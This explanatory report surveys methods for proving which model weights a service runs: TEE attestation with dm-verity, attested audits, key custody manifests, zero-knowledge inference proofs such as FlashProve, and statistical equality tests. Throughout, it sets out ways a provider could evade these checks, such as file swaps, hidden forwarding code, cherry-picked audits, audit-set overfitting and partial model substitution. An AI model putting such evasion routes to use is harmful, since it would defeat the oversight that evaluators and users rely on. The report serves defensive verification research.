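Building the tree is a one-time job. Tinfoil needed 4 minutes and 5 seconds for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at 183 gigabytes, and 13 minutes and 25 seconds for Kimi K2, at 554 gigabytes. Verification also made the first read of all the files take about 80% longer on fast disks, so a server that could otherwise read 140 gigabytes in 28 seconds would need about 50. Linux 6.19 makes such reads roughly 35% faster, and Tinfoil plans to use it. This delay occurs only when a server loads a model, so it doesn't slow the replies.

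A third party can reproduce the root hash if the weights are public. Tinfoil's *Model weights* explains that the hash depends only on the exact version of the model on Hugging Face and a numbered specification of the file layout. A customer can download that version, run Modelwrap and compare the result with the value in the attestation report. The root hash is not the SHA-256 digest of any weight file, so evaluators who want their results to be easy to match should publish the root hash and the file digests.

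For private weights, customers can see whether the root hash changes from day to day, but they can't tell which model it belongs to. This lets them detect silent updates, but they can't connect the model with an evaluation unless the evaluation report contains the same hash.

### Hashing the weights once

Some designs don't use dm-verity. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a measured program inside the TEE hashes the weights once at start-up and signs the digest together with a nonce. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) suggests a similar design for a company that keeps its weights secret but serves them with open-source software. The client trusts the digest because it can read the code that computed it.

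This method is simpler and can produce an ordinary digest, which is easier to compare with an evaluation report. But the program has to hash the copy it will use. If it hashes the file on disk and then reads the disk again to load the model, the operator could swap the file in between. Tinfoil rejects a plain signature check for this reason. With dm-verity, the swap fails because the kernel checks each block as the server reads it.

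In both designs, the check ends before the model starts to answer. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the TEE prevents the operator from accessing them, but the software inside the TEE can still change them. An inference server might quantise the weights as it loads them, as bitsandbytes does, or a bug might attach a tensor to the wrong name. The measurement identifies the server program and its settings, so a customer can find out what the program should do with the weights. To confirm that the program did this, someone would have to hash the tensors in GPU memory, as Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry does. Running Sentry inside a TEE would make the check close to an engineer's readback.

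### Linking the evaluation to the reply

Knowing the digest of the served weights is useful only if someone has tested weights that have that digest. Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits to link a test result to each reply. Its three protocols each run in a TEE and end with a signed attestation.

| Protocol | What enters the TEE | What the attestation links |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The full model | The digest of the full model and the digest of its quantised version |
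| Audit | The quantised model, the test program and the test questions | The digests of the model and the test, and the result |
| Inference | The model and a user's prompt | The digest of the model, the prompt, the reply and the test result |

All three protocols begin the same way. The TEE starts from a published software image, creates a key pair and attests to the public key. The developer checks this attestation, encrypts the model with that public key and uploads it. In the audit, the evaluator uploads the test in the same way, so the questions stay hidden from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. The TEE runs the test program in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can't interfere with the measurements, and releases only the overall result. Attestations from the preparation and the audit go into a public log.

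The digests connect the attestations. Suppose the preparation turned a model with digest A into a quantised version with digest B. The audit attestation must contain B to show that the test was run on the quantised version. When a server starts the inference protocol, it downloads both attestations from the log, hashes the weights the developer uploads, and shuts down if the digest is not B. A user who receives a reply can trace it through the attestations to the test result without seeing the weights.

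The preparation protocol works even for conversions that nobody can repeat exactly, because the attestation records the digest of the file that the conversion run produced. For example, default builds of llama.cpp produce different bytes on Arm and x86 machines.

Schnabl and colleagues also allow a developer to have the quantised version audited and then serve the full model. The attestations prove that the quantised version was derived from the full model, and the audit is treated as an approximate audit of the full model. This is the weakest use of the system because the evaluators never tested the weights being served. Premise 4 would need separate evidence that the two versions behave alike. Serving the audited version avoids the problem.

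### The prototype and its limits

The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, which had no GPU access and too little memory for large models. Schnabl and colleagues used a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and sent it 500 prompts for each of three tests: summarising news, answering multiple-choice questions and responding to toxic messages. They repeated the tests on ordinary processors and on a GPU, where the model ran at 16 bits. Speed is measured in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

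| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%, but it doubled the cost, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. Most of the overhead came from working without a GPU. The enclave took 110 times as long as a GPU and cost 48 times as much per token. Schnabl and colleagues' figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for the ordinary processor without the enclave. An evaluation that generates a million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave and less than an hour and a half on the GPU.

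Nothing in the accuracy figures suggests that the enclave changed the model's behaviour. The three set-ups without a GPU used the same 4-bit weights, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences between them to random sampling of the replies. With 500 questions, differences of two or three points are not unusual. In a separate comparison outside the enclave, using 4-bit instead of 8-bit weights lowered accuracy on this test only slightly, from 57.5% to 56.2%, counting only valid answers.

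Newer GPUs have removed most of the prototype's hardware limits. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference, and noted that such GPUs could not yet work together. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models with confidential mode on and off, using a machine with eight B200 GPUs that encrypt the traffic between them. For MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion weights, confidential mode reduced output by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight.

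Achieving these figures requires careful configuration. With standard software settings, Asad and Grunseid saw losses of 30 to 40%, mostly because each command to the GPU takes longer in confidential mode. They work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the technology, but others have also found low overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead below 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, found the delay negligible for models of about 32 billion weights and above.

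Most models no longer need to be quantised to fit in memory for an audit. Eight B200 GPUs have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, so Llama 4 Maverick, at 800 gigabytes, would fit at full precision. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the time that attestation adds at start-up, or models spread over several machines, where they expect encryption to be harder.

### Who offers attestation in 2026

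Customers can already buy attested inference for some models. Tinfoil's customers can verify the weights on every request. A Microsoft Azure service runs a language model in a TEE and, according to Bicakci, publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. Covering the system prompt also helps with premise 4.

Cohere offers an encrypted version of Model Vault, its hosting service that gives each customer dedicated machines. The encrypted version was in beta in 2026. Cohere's client checks the attestation in every session and does not send the prompt if anything fails to match. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* says the client checks the firmware, the kernel, a dm-verity hash of the system files, the policy that controls which programs may run, and the GPU's firmware and driver. It does not list a separate digest of the weights. Cohere's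 *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* states that any change to the model changes the measurements, so a customer could notice an unannounced update. Matching the model to an evaluation report would be harder, because the customer would need Cohere to publish which measurement belongs to which weights.

The largest providers do not offer attestation in their main products. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Google nor Amazon offers it through the interfaces developers use to reach hosted models, although both rent out TEEs. Anthropic and OpenAI do not document confidential inference for their own interfaces. Because the hardware is ready, *Beyond Training* estimates that providers could comply if a regulator required attested inference within two to three years.

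Anthropic has said that it is working on the technology. Its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces a report with the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, on servers that can decrypt data only after they have been verified as trustworthy. One of Anthropic's two stated motives is to protect the weights from theft. A forum essay, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, predicts that this motive will lead frontier developers to adopt such systems, because the protections that keep users' prompts private also protect the weights.

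Neither text is mainly about proving which model was tested, but a server that has to identify itself before it can decrypt the weights already has most of what such a proof needs. Anthropic would only have to include the weights' digest in the attestation and let evaluators record it.

### Keys that depend on attestation

The Weight Custody Manifest applies attestation to weights that leave the developer's own servers. OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released it in September 2026 for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own machines. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of approved serving software, and both the developer and the custodian of the key sign it. The weights arrive encrypted. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, describes how a server gets the key:

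1. The server asks a key service for a single-use challenge.
2. It returns an attestation that contains the challenge and a fresh public key.
3. The key service compares the measurements with the manifest.
4. If they match, it encrypts the decryption key so that only this server can read it.

The server must then renew its permission at set intervals. If the permission lapses, the server must stop serving and erase the key. NVIDIA has published a similar reference design. According to the company's *Architecture Summary*, the model stays encrypted until the hardware and software pass attestation.

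The public demonstration of the manifest tests only the logic. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the demonstration runs the key service and the server in one ordinary Python program, with synthetic attestations and a placeholder key. The program releases the key for an approved measurement and withholds it for a changed one. All 91 of the standard's published test cases pass, but they also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The evidence that the exchange works on real hardware comes from its designer, OPAQUE, which says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers.

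With this approach, unapproved software can't load the evaluated weights at all, so nobody has to notice a warning and act on it. But an operator could still leave the approved weights encrypted on the disk and serve a different model, so users would still need an attestation tied to their own session.

Each company currently presents its evidence in its own format, which makes outside checking a lot of work. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation took over TRACE, a shared format for attested records that OPAQUE developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. If hosting companies adopt it, a regulator could check several of them with the same tool.

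### Trust in the chip maker and the software

Attestation reduces the need to trust the operator, but the customer has to trust the chip maker instead. Whoever controls the manufacturer's signing keys could vouch for a machine that runs anything. Cohere's *Security Model* adds that outsiders can't inspect some of the low-level firmware because it is closed, though attestation can show its version.

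Trusting the chip maker instead of the company that sells the model is still an improvement in most cases, because the chip maker has much less to gain from a false claim about one model. The improvement is smaller when the company that vouches for the hardware also operates the servers, as Amazon did in the Attestable Audits prototype. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each user can choose which attestation to believe. This makes confidentiality harder to protect, because a flaw in any one of the systems could leak the weights or the test questions. Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in the hardware, but they need more computing.

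Researchers have shown that attackers can sometimes defeat a TEE's protections if they have physical access to the server or can observe side effects such as timing. Imamura therefore recommends that a party with no stake in the result host the machines that run audits, and considers cloud providers natural candidates.

The software inside the TEE matters as much as the hardware. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that its design does not protect against malicious software images or vulnerable inference code. Siddique warns that an approved measurement identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. A server program could load the evaluated weights, pass every check and then forward difficult prompts to another model. The measurement would still be correct, because the forwarding code would be part of the approved program. Only someone who reads the source code would find the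 forwarding code, so attestation of closed serving software is much weaker evidence for premise 3.

### Fleets and frequent updates

A popular model runs on many servers, and a customer doesn't know in advance which one will process their prompt. Cohere therefore shares the decryption keys for prompts only among servers that have passed attestation under the same policy. The load balancer can then send a prompt to any of these servers, and a server that failed attestation can't read it.

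Updates complicate the check because operators patch their software often, and every patch changes the measurement. While an update spreads through the fleet, the client has to accept both the old and new versions. If old versions are never removed from the approved list, the operator could later go back to one with a known flaw. Short-lived permissions, such as those in the Weight Custody Manifest, limit how long an outdated server can keep running.

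Identifying the weights separately from the software makes updates easier to manage. Tinfoil can replace the serving software without changing the root hash of the weights, and a customer can see from the attestation which of the two changed. Imamura's audit certificates similarly refer to the digest of the weights and remain usable on any number of servers. If the chip maker revokes the firmware version on which an audit ran, the developer must repeat the audit and replace the certificate. This takes little work for an automatic benchmark, but much more if the original test took weeks.

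New weights need a new evaluation, and attestation can't reduce that work. If a model were updated as often as deepseek-chat, which had ten documented releases in nineteen months, evaluators would have to test a version about every two months. Attestation would at least show users when the server had switched to a version with no evaluation results.

### Digests that nobody evaluated

A server can prove that it runs weights with a certain digest even if no evaluator has ever seen those weights. Imamura observes that when the weights are secret, the client learns only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE". An operator could advertise this proof as verified AI, and customers might easily take it for a safety claim.

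Imamura's remedy is to run the evaluation itself in a TEE and issue a certificate that links the digest to the result, much as Attestable Audits does. For a language model, the certificate could contain its score on a test of resistance to malicious prompts. Imamura has so far built this only for a short Python program, which a standard security scanner examined inside a TEE.

A developer could also run many audits and show only the favourable certificates, each of which would be genuine. Imamura advises customers and regulators to specify in advance which tests and settings they require. They could also ask for every audit to appear in a public log before its result is known, although a developer could still practise in private.

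Many safety evaluations can't be run as an automatic program, because experts spend weeks talking to the model and changing their approach as they learn. Attestation can help with these evaluations too. If a closed model's API ran in a TEE with open serving software, the evaluator's client could verify the digest of the weights in each session, and the evaluator could print that digest in the report. Users could later compare it with the digest in their own sessions. Neither they nor the evaluator would need a copy of the weights.

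## Cryptographic proof that a reply came from the committed weights

Attestation still requires the customer to trust the chip maker. A provider can remove that need by sending a mathematical proof with its reply, which the customer checks on an ordinary computer. The proof shows that a particular set of weights turns this prompt into this reply. It doesn't show which machine did the work, but the customer has what they need from premise 3 if the identified weights would have produced exactly this reply.

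### How a provider builds a proof

The provider first publishes a commitment, such as the root hash of a Merkle tree. This short value binds the provider to particular weights without revealing them. Mixing random data into the hashes stops outsiders from testing guesses about the weights.

Software then expresses the model's computation as equations that link the prompt, the weights, the intermediate results and the reply. Additions and multiplications translate directly. Other steps, such as the exponential function in the attention layers, become lookups in a fixed table, and the provider proves that each input-output pair is in the table. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) divides a mixture-of-experts layer into provable pieces, including the step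 that selects the sub-networks.

After running the model, the provider computes a proof that all the equations hold. The customer's program, called the verifier, needs only the proof, the commitment, the prompt and the reply.

Cryptographers ask for three properties in such a proof. Completeness means an honest provider can produce a proof that the verifier accepts. Without it, a dishonest provider could blame a missing proof on a technical fault. Soundness means nobody can get a false statement past the verifier, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, so the weights stay secret. A zkSNARK is a short proof that has all three properties and that the verifier can check without exchanging messages with the provider.

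### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

A language model spends most of its time multiplying matrices, and a verifier can check a matrix product with much less work than computing it. Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The provider states that the product C = AB has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

In Freivalds' check, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, the verifier picks a random vector r, say (3, 2), and multiplies both sides by it:

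- B × r = (5×3 + 6×2, 7×3 + 8×2) = (27, 37)
- A × (27, 37) = (1×27 + 2×37, 3×27 + 4×37) = (101, 229)
- C × r = (19×3 + 22×2, 43×3 + 50×2) = (101, 229)

The results agree. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, the last line would have given (101, 231). For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, computing the product the usual way takes a billion multiplications and the check takes three million.

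The check misses an error in C only if r happens to cancel it. If a row of C contains a wrong entry, only one value of the number in r that multiplies that entry makes the row come out right, whatever the other numbers in r are. If the verifier picks each number at random from two billion possibilities, the chance of missing the error is at most one in two billion.

This works only if the provider fixes C before it learns r. A provider that knew r was (3, 2) could change the second row of C to (45, 47), since 45×3 + 47×2 is also 229. In real systems, the provider therefore commits to its intermediate results first. The random numbers are usually derived by hashing those commitments, so the verifier doesn't have to send them. A cheating provider could then try many false results in private until one passed, so designers make the chance of a false result passing far smaller than one in two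 billion.

Real verifiers also never see the matrices. With a method called sum-check, the prover reduces a claim about a huge sum, one variable at a time, to a claim about a single random combination of the committed numbers. The prover then proves that claim against the commitment. *Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025) argues that the fastest proof systems use this method to reduce the two main parts of the prover's work, committing to data and proving that the data are valid.

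Most proof systems keep only the remainder after division by a fixed prime number, which can make a false equation hold. If the prime were 101, for example, 60 + 60 = 19 would hold. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, uses a prime of about two billion and limits the size of every intermediate number, so that an equation can't hold merely because a sum exceeded the prime.

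### What FlashProve achieved

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The company had publicly promised such a prototype, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights are public. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists these results for one H100 GPU and 24 processor cores.

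| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving 24 requests together | 111 tokens per second |
| Proving a single request | 17 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 megabytes |
| Verifying a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |

FlashProve takes about three minutes and 40 seconds to prove a full batch of 24 requests of up to 1,024 tokens each, and about one minute to prove a single request, so the proof arrives well after the reply. The verifier needs no GPU and finishes in about 21 seconds even on one thread. Constantin reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve proves that many in about nine seconds in a full batch, although the two tests may have used different hardware.

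Only about 17 billion of Maverick's weights are active for each token, which reduces the prover's work because that work depends on the active weights. Even so, Pogorelec reports that proving adds about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. A provider that proved every request would need roughly 70 to 95 GPUs generating proofs for every GPU answering users.

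The speed figures count all the tokens the model processes, but by default a proof covers only one output token, showing that the committed model rates it most likely to follow the given text. According to Solberg, an optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser rule. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which most services use to choose tokens, and a reply that someone has cut short passes as complete.

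Claude helped build FlashProve. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. These proofs cover the protocol as written in Lean, but not the paper's description of it or the programs that people run. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that all three versions match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

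The release includes a fast verifier in C++ and a slow one in Lean, and the two agreed on every test proof. The prover is not formally verified. A bug in it could leak information about the weights or produce proofs that fail, but it couldn't make a correct verifier accept a false statement. A customer who cares only about the model's identity can therefore focus on the verifier, while the prover is more of a concern for a developer with secret weights.

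### The version of the model that the proof covers

These proofs need a computation with exactly one correct result, which ordinary floating-point serving doesn't provide. FlashProve therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only integers and tables. Solberg reports that this version starts from a third party's 4-bit copy of Maverick's weights. A FlashProve proof covers only that integer version, not Meta's 16-bit Maverick or the 8-bit version used as the speed baseline.

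On two sets of Wikipedia text, the integer version's most likely next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. At the lower rate, if differences were independent from one position to the next, the two versions would write the same first 20 tokens about a quarter of the time.

Differently worded answers are not necessarily worse. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B disagreed with the 16-bit model even more often, at 13.7% of positions. But integer versions of two newer Qwen models stayed within 1.6 points of the originals on a broad knowledge test and within 1.7 points on school mathematics. FlashProve includes no such tests, and neither project measured refusals or dangerous capabilities, so the safest course is to evaluate the integer version itself.

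A provider would then have to serve that version as well. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that providers don't run integer versions, and that an honest provider can't prove a reply when its floating-point model has chosen a different token than the integer version. Solberg avoids this mismatch by serving the integer model directly. On one GPU, Solberg's server takes 1.86 seconds to read a 4,096-token request and write 16 tokens, compared with about 1.1 seconds for a standard 8-bit server. The proof takes another 92.5 seconds and costs about six cents.

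The proof covers the whole reply, including the random choice of tokens and where the reply ends. The customer supplies a random number that helps determine those choices, so the provider can't pick a convenient one. The customer also has to see the full prompt, which rules out hidden instructions and so supports premise 4.

Converting the original weights to integers always gives the same result, so for a public model, anyone can repeat the conversion and compute the commitment that the proof should contain. This links a published checkpoint to a reply bit for bit, without any guesswork about compilers.

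Developers can't use Sable in its present form for closed models, because it isn't zero-knowledge. Every proof reveals a small part of the committed data, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover all the weights.

### Joining an evaluation to a reply

The same commitment can appear in the proof of a test result and in the proof of a user's reply. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first end-to-end demonstration of this idea. The developer runs the model on a set of test questions and produces a proof for each answer. Every proof contains the same digest of the weights. The developer publishes the answers and proofs, so anyone can verify them and calculate the score.

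A user who later doubts a reply can challenge the developer to prove which weights produced it. If the proof contains the digest from the evaluation, the evaluated weights produced the reply. The developer can answer users immediately and compute proofs later, provided it keeps the necessary data. It can also combine the proofs from the evaluation into one that reveals only the score, which stops competitors from training on the model's answers.

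South and colleagues worked with image classifiers and small language models, including one with GPT-2's design that they tested on a sample of programming problems. Proof systems now handle much larger models, up to 400 billion weights in the case of FlashProve. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents another system for complete language-model inference.

FlashProve is already fast enough for a modest evaluation. Multiple-choice questions suit its default setting because the answer can be a single token. For 500 questions of 1,024 tokens each, proving would take about 77 minutes on one H100. The proofs would fill 9.4 gigabytes, and an evaluator could verify them in under two and a half hours. Many of the most important safety evaluations have a model work through a long task on a computer, which exceeds the 1,024-token limit.

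Proofs would help most with closed models that an evaluator can reach only through an API. If each answer came with a proof, the evaluator would not have to trust the developer about which weights produced the test answers. The evaluator could also publish the commitment in the report, so that users could check their own proofs against it.

A FlashProve commitment runs out after about 16 million requests. A new commitment to the same weights uses new random data and looks unrelated to the old one. The developer would have to prove that both contain the same weights, or users could no longer connect their replies to the evaluation.

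### Certified scores that don't carry over

A valid proof of a test score can still mislead people about the model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines schemes that certify a model's accuracy or fairness without revealing its weights. Most of these schemes guarantee only how the model behaves on a fixed set of audit data. A dishonest provider could prepare the training data so that a model was certified as more than 99% accurate on the audit set but scored below 30% on new examples of the same kind.

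Comparing commitments would not have exposed the deception, because nobody swapped the model or forged a proof. The provider had in effect trained for the test. Luck and colleagues define stricter security requirements and give a general protocol that provably meets them. An evaluator can already make such preparation harder by choosing new questions after the developer has committed to the weights. The verifier in Freivalds' check must not reveal r too early for the same reason.

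### Checking only a sample

Most schemes with lower overhead check only part of the computation. Song's FlashProve-Next leaves the provider's floating-point software unchanged and records its intermediate results. After the reply, the prover selects pieces of the computation at random and proves that each is correct to within a rounding tolerance. It draws 105 pieces from each of three groups. If half of the computation is wrong, each random piece has an even chance of exposing it, so the chance that 105 pieces all miss it is 1 in 2^105. The system needs this many pieces because a provider could secretly retry until it got a sample that missed the errors.

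Song acknowledges that at this default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, make far more than half of the pieces wrong. That argument is reasonable for a customer worried about being overcharged, but it does little to reassure a safety evaluator, because someone could change a model's behaviour by editing a few layers. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% requires 2,073 pieces and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

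Sampling hasn't yet made this system fast, either. With a weaker setting, it needed 450 seconds to prove a reply from a model with 0.6 billion weights. Part of the argument for zero knowledge is also unfinished. The system's main advantage over FlashProve is that it covers the floating-point model that providers serve.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces the provider's work from minutes to milliseconds. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run. The verifier picks a random output value and recomputes it from the values and weights that feed into it. It then picks one of those values at random and repeats the step, layer by layer, until it reaches the prompt. Checking isolated values worked less well because two models often differ noticeably only in their last layers.

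In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the method caught every model that behaved very differently from the committed one, and several attempts to forge intermediate values failed. But the guarantee covers only substantially different models, so a small, targeted edit could escape detection. The method also reveals some of the weights. The techniques for computing on hidden data in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) also have weaker guarantees than a zero-knowledge proof, but they are about 15 times faster for one pass through Llama-2-7B.

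A checker who holds the weights can recompute some replies instead of using proofs. Anchuri and colleagues also describe a version for two competing servers, which assumes that at least one is honest. If the servers' answers differ, a referee compares the two computations at their halfway points, then keeps halving the disputed part until one step remains, and checks that step directly. Neither arrangement suits a closed model with one provider.

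South and colleagues suggest proving randomly chosen replies in full, which keeps the full guarantee for each challenged reply. At FlashProve's overhead of 72 times, proving one request in a thousand would add about 7% to a provider's GPU time. The provider must not know in advance which replies it will have to prove. If it had substituted another model in 5% of its replies, 59 random challenges would have a 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%, chance of exposing at least one substitution. But if it had switched models for only one reply in 10,000, the same 59 challenges would miss every substitution more than 99% of the time.

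## Testing which model is served from its outputs

Attestation and cryptographic proofs both need the provider's cooperation, and most providers offer neither. Without them, a customer or an outside evaluator can examine only the replies. If the weights are public, they can send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model (the reference) and compare the replies. With a closed model, they can at best compare new replies with ones they saved during the evaluation. But two copies of the same weights often answer the same prompt differently, so a single differing reply is weak evidence that the weights differ.

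### Why the same weights give different replies

To choose the next token, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The server turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, the draw follows the model's own probabilities. At temperature 0, the server always takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

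Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the replies can still vary. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through Qwen3-235B, a large open model, using greedy decoding and got 80 different replies.

The variation comes from rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on its order, as it probably did for the importance matrices. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an example with three numbers:

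- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰, so it disappears. The sums inside a model are much less extreme, and the order of addition usually affects only the last digits. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, say 14.2031 and 14.2030, that tiny change can put the other token ahead. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the reply may differ.

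The same prompt can get slightly different scores at different times, mainly because the load on the server changes. A server processes many users' prompts together in a batch, which grows and shrinks with traffic. The programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, called kernels, divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes to save time, which can slightly change the results. In mixture-of-experts models, other users' prompts in the batch can even affect which sub-networks process a token. Many engineers instead blame the GPU's parallel threads, which can finish in an unpredictable order. Chugh, in *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, calls this explanation "mostly wrong". Willison quotes Thinking Machines as explaining that a typical pass through a language model usually contains no additions whose order depends on which thread finishes first.

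### Batch-invariant kernels

A batch-invariant kernel divides each sum the same way whatever the batch size. If the weights, the software and the type of GPU also stay the same, a prompt always produces the same scores, bit for bit. A checker with an identical set-up could then compare greedy replies token by token, and any difference would mean that the weights, the software or the type of GPU differed.

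These kernels are slower because they can't use the fastest method for each batch size. Estimates of the overhead of full determinism vary widely. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), by Morph, a company that sells AI code editing, puts it at about 34%. Thinking Machines has reportedly reduced it to 5%, and DeepSeek reportedly found it minimal. Both companies are said to use deterministic software in production training runs, so the technique works at scale, but there is less evidence about public services.

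A training run is also an easier case, because one company controls all the machines. Hosting companies use several types of GPU and often write their own kernels, and two batch-invariant kernels can still give different results. Karvonen and colleagues therefore expect that comparisons between companies will need statistical tests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several services with greedy decoding and ran the same prompts on their own copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The outputs never matched exactly, so a test that required identical replies would have flagged every service.

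### Comparing two samples of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a standard problem in statistics. The checker collects many replies from both the service and the reference, using the same prompts and settings. The test then estimates whether both samples could have come from the same distribution, meaning that each possible reply is as likely from one source as from the other.

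The test counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose the reference completes a sentence as "It was cold" and "It was dark", and the service completes it as "It felt cold" and "It felt dark". The two reference replies agree at two positions, and so do the two service replies. The four pairs with one reply from each source agree at 2, 1, 1 and 2 positions, or 1.5 on average. The distance between the samples, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is the agreement within each sample minus twice the agreement between them:

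2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1

For two samples from the same distribution, the distance is 0 on average. To judge whether 1 is unusually large, the checker can randomly divide the four replies into two pairs and compute the distance again. Of the three possible divisions, two give a distance of 1 and the third gives −2, so the observed value is not unusual and four replies are too few to tell. With hundreds of replies, the software tries perhaps a thousand random divisions. It reports a difference if the observed distance is larger than, say, 95% of the distances from those divisions, which limits false alarms to about 5%.

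Gao and colleagues tested this on known changes to five models. They used 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages, asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens and collected an average of ten replies per passage. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a change, was 77.4% across quantised versions and versions with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the model was fine-tuned on computer code and tested on Wikipedia passages. It detected every swap to a model from another family, but missed about a quarter of swaps between the 8- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1.

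In the summer of 2024, they applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, each offering one of four Llama models through one of nine companies. An endpoint failed only if its replies differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights that Meta had released. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon Bedrock. Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, and the paper states that no provider saw the results before publication. Running one set of prompts on one endpoint cost less than a dollar.

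A failed test shows that the replies differ, but not why. Perplexity's replies to a given prompt were unusually similar, which a lower temperature could explain as well as different weights could. A pass is also hard to interpret. Together AI disclosed that it quantised models, yet all its endpoints passed. Either those endpoints ran unquantised weights, or the test missed the change.

### Quantised models and partial substitution

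Cai and colleagues examined how well such methods work when a provider tries to hide a substitution. They first trained classifiers on 10,000 replies from each version of a model to distinguish the original from an 8-bit copy. Across four models, two 8-bit formats and four types of classifier, accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than chance. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, and models of different sizes from one series with about 80%.

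Asking the model for its name works no better. The models could usually name their family and developer, but they gave correct details of their size or number format less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" also led models from other companies to misidentify themselves. Quantisation was hard to detect with benchmarks too, since Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a broad multiple-choice test and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. A provider that keeps its temperature setting secret can also blame a low score on that setting.

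Careful quantisation is hard to detect because it leaves most of the text the same, which is also why companies like it. Karvonen and colleagues often found that more than 95% of tokens were unchanged after a small alteration to the serving set-up. The few tokens that differ are hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between replies.

The two-sample test also did worse in this audit. Against 8-bit copies of smaller models, its power was usually close to 5%, the rate at which it would flag an honest service. Gao and colleagues had found it strong against 8-bit copies, so its power seems to depend heavily on the model and the set-up. It worked better on larger models, but its power fell to about 5% again when the provider mixed genuine and substituted replies and only 20% came from the 8-bit copy.

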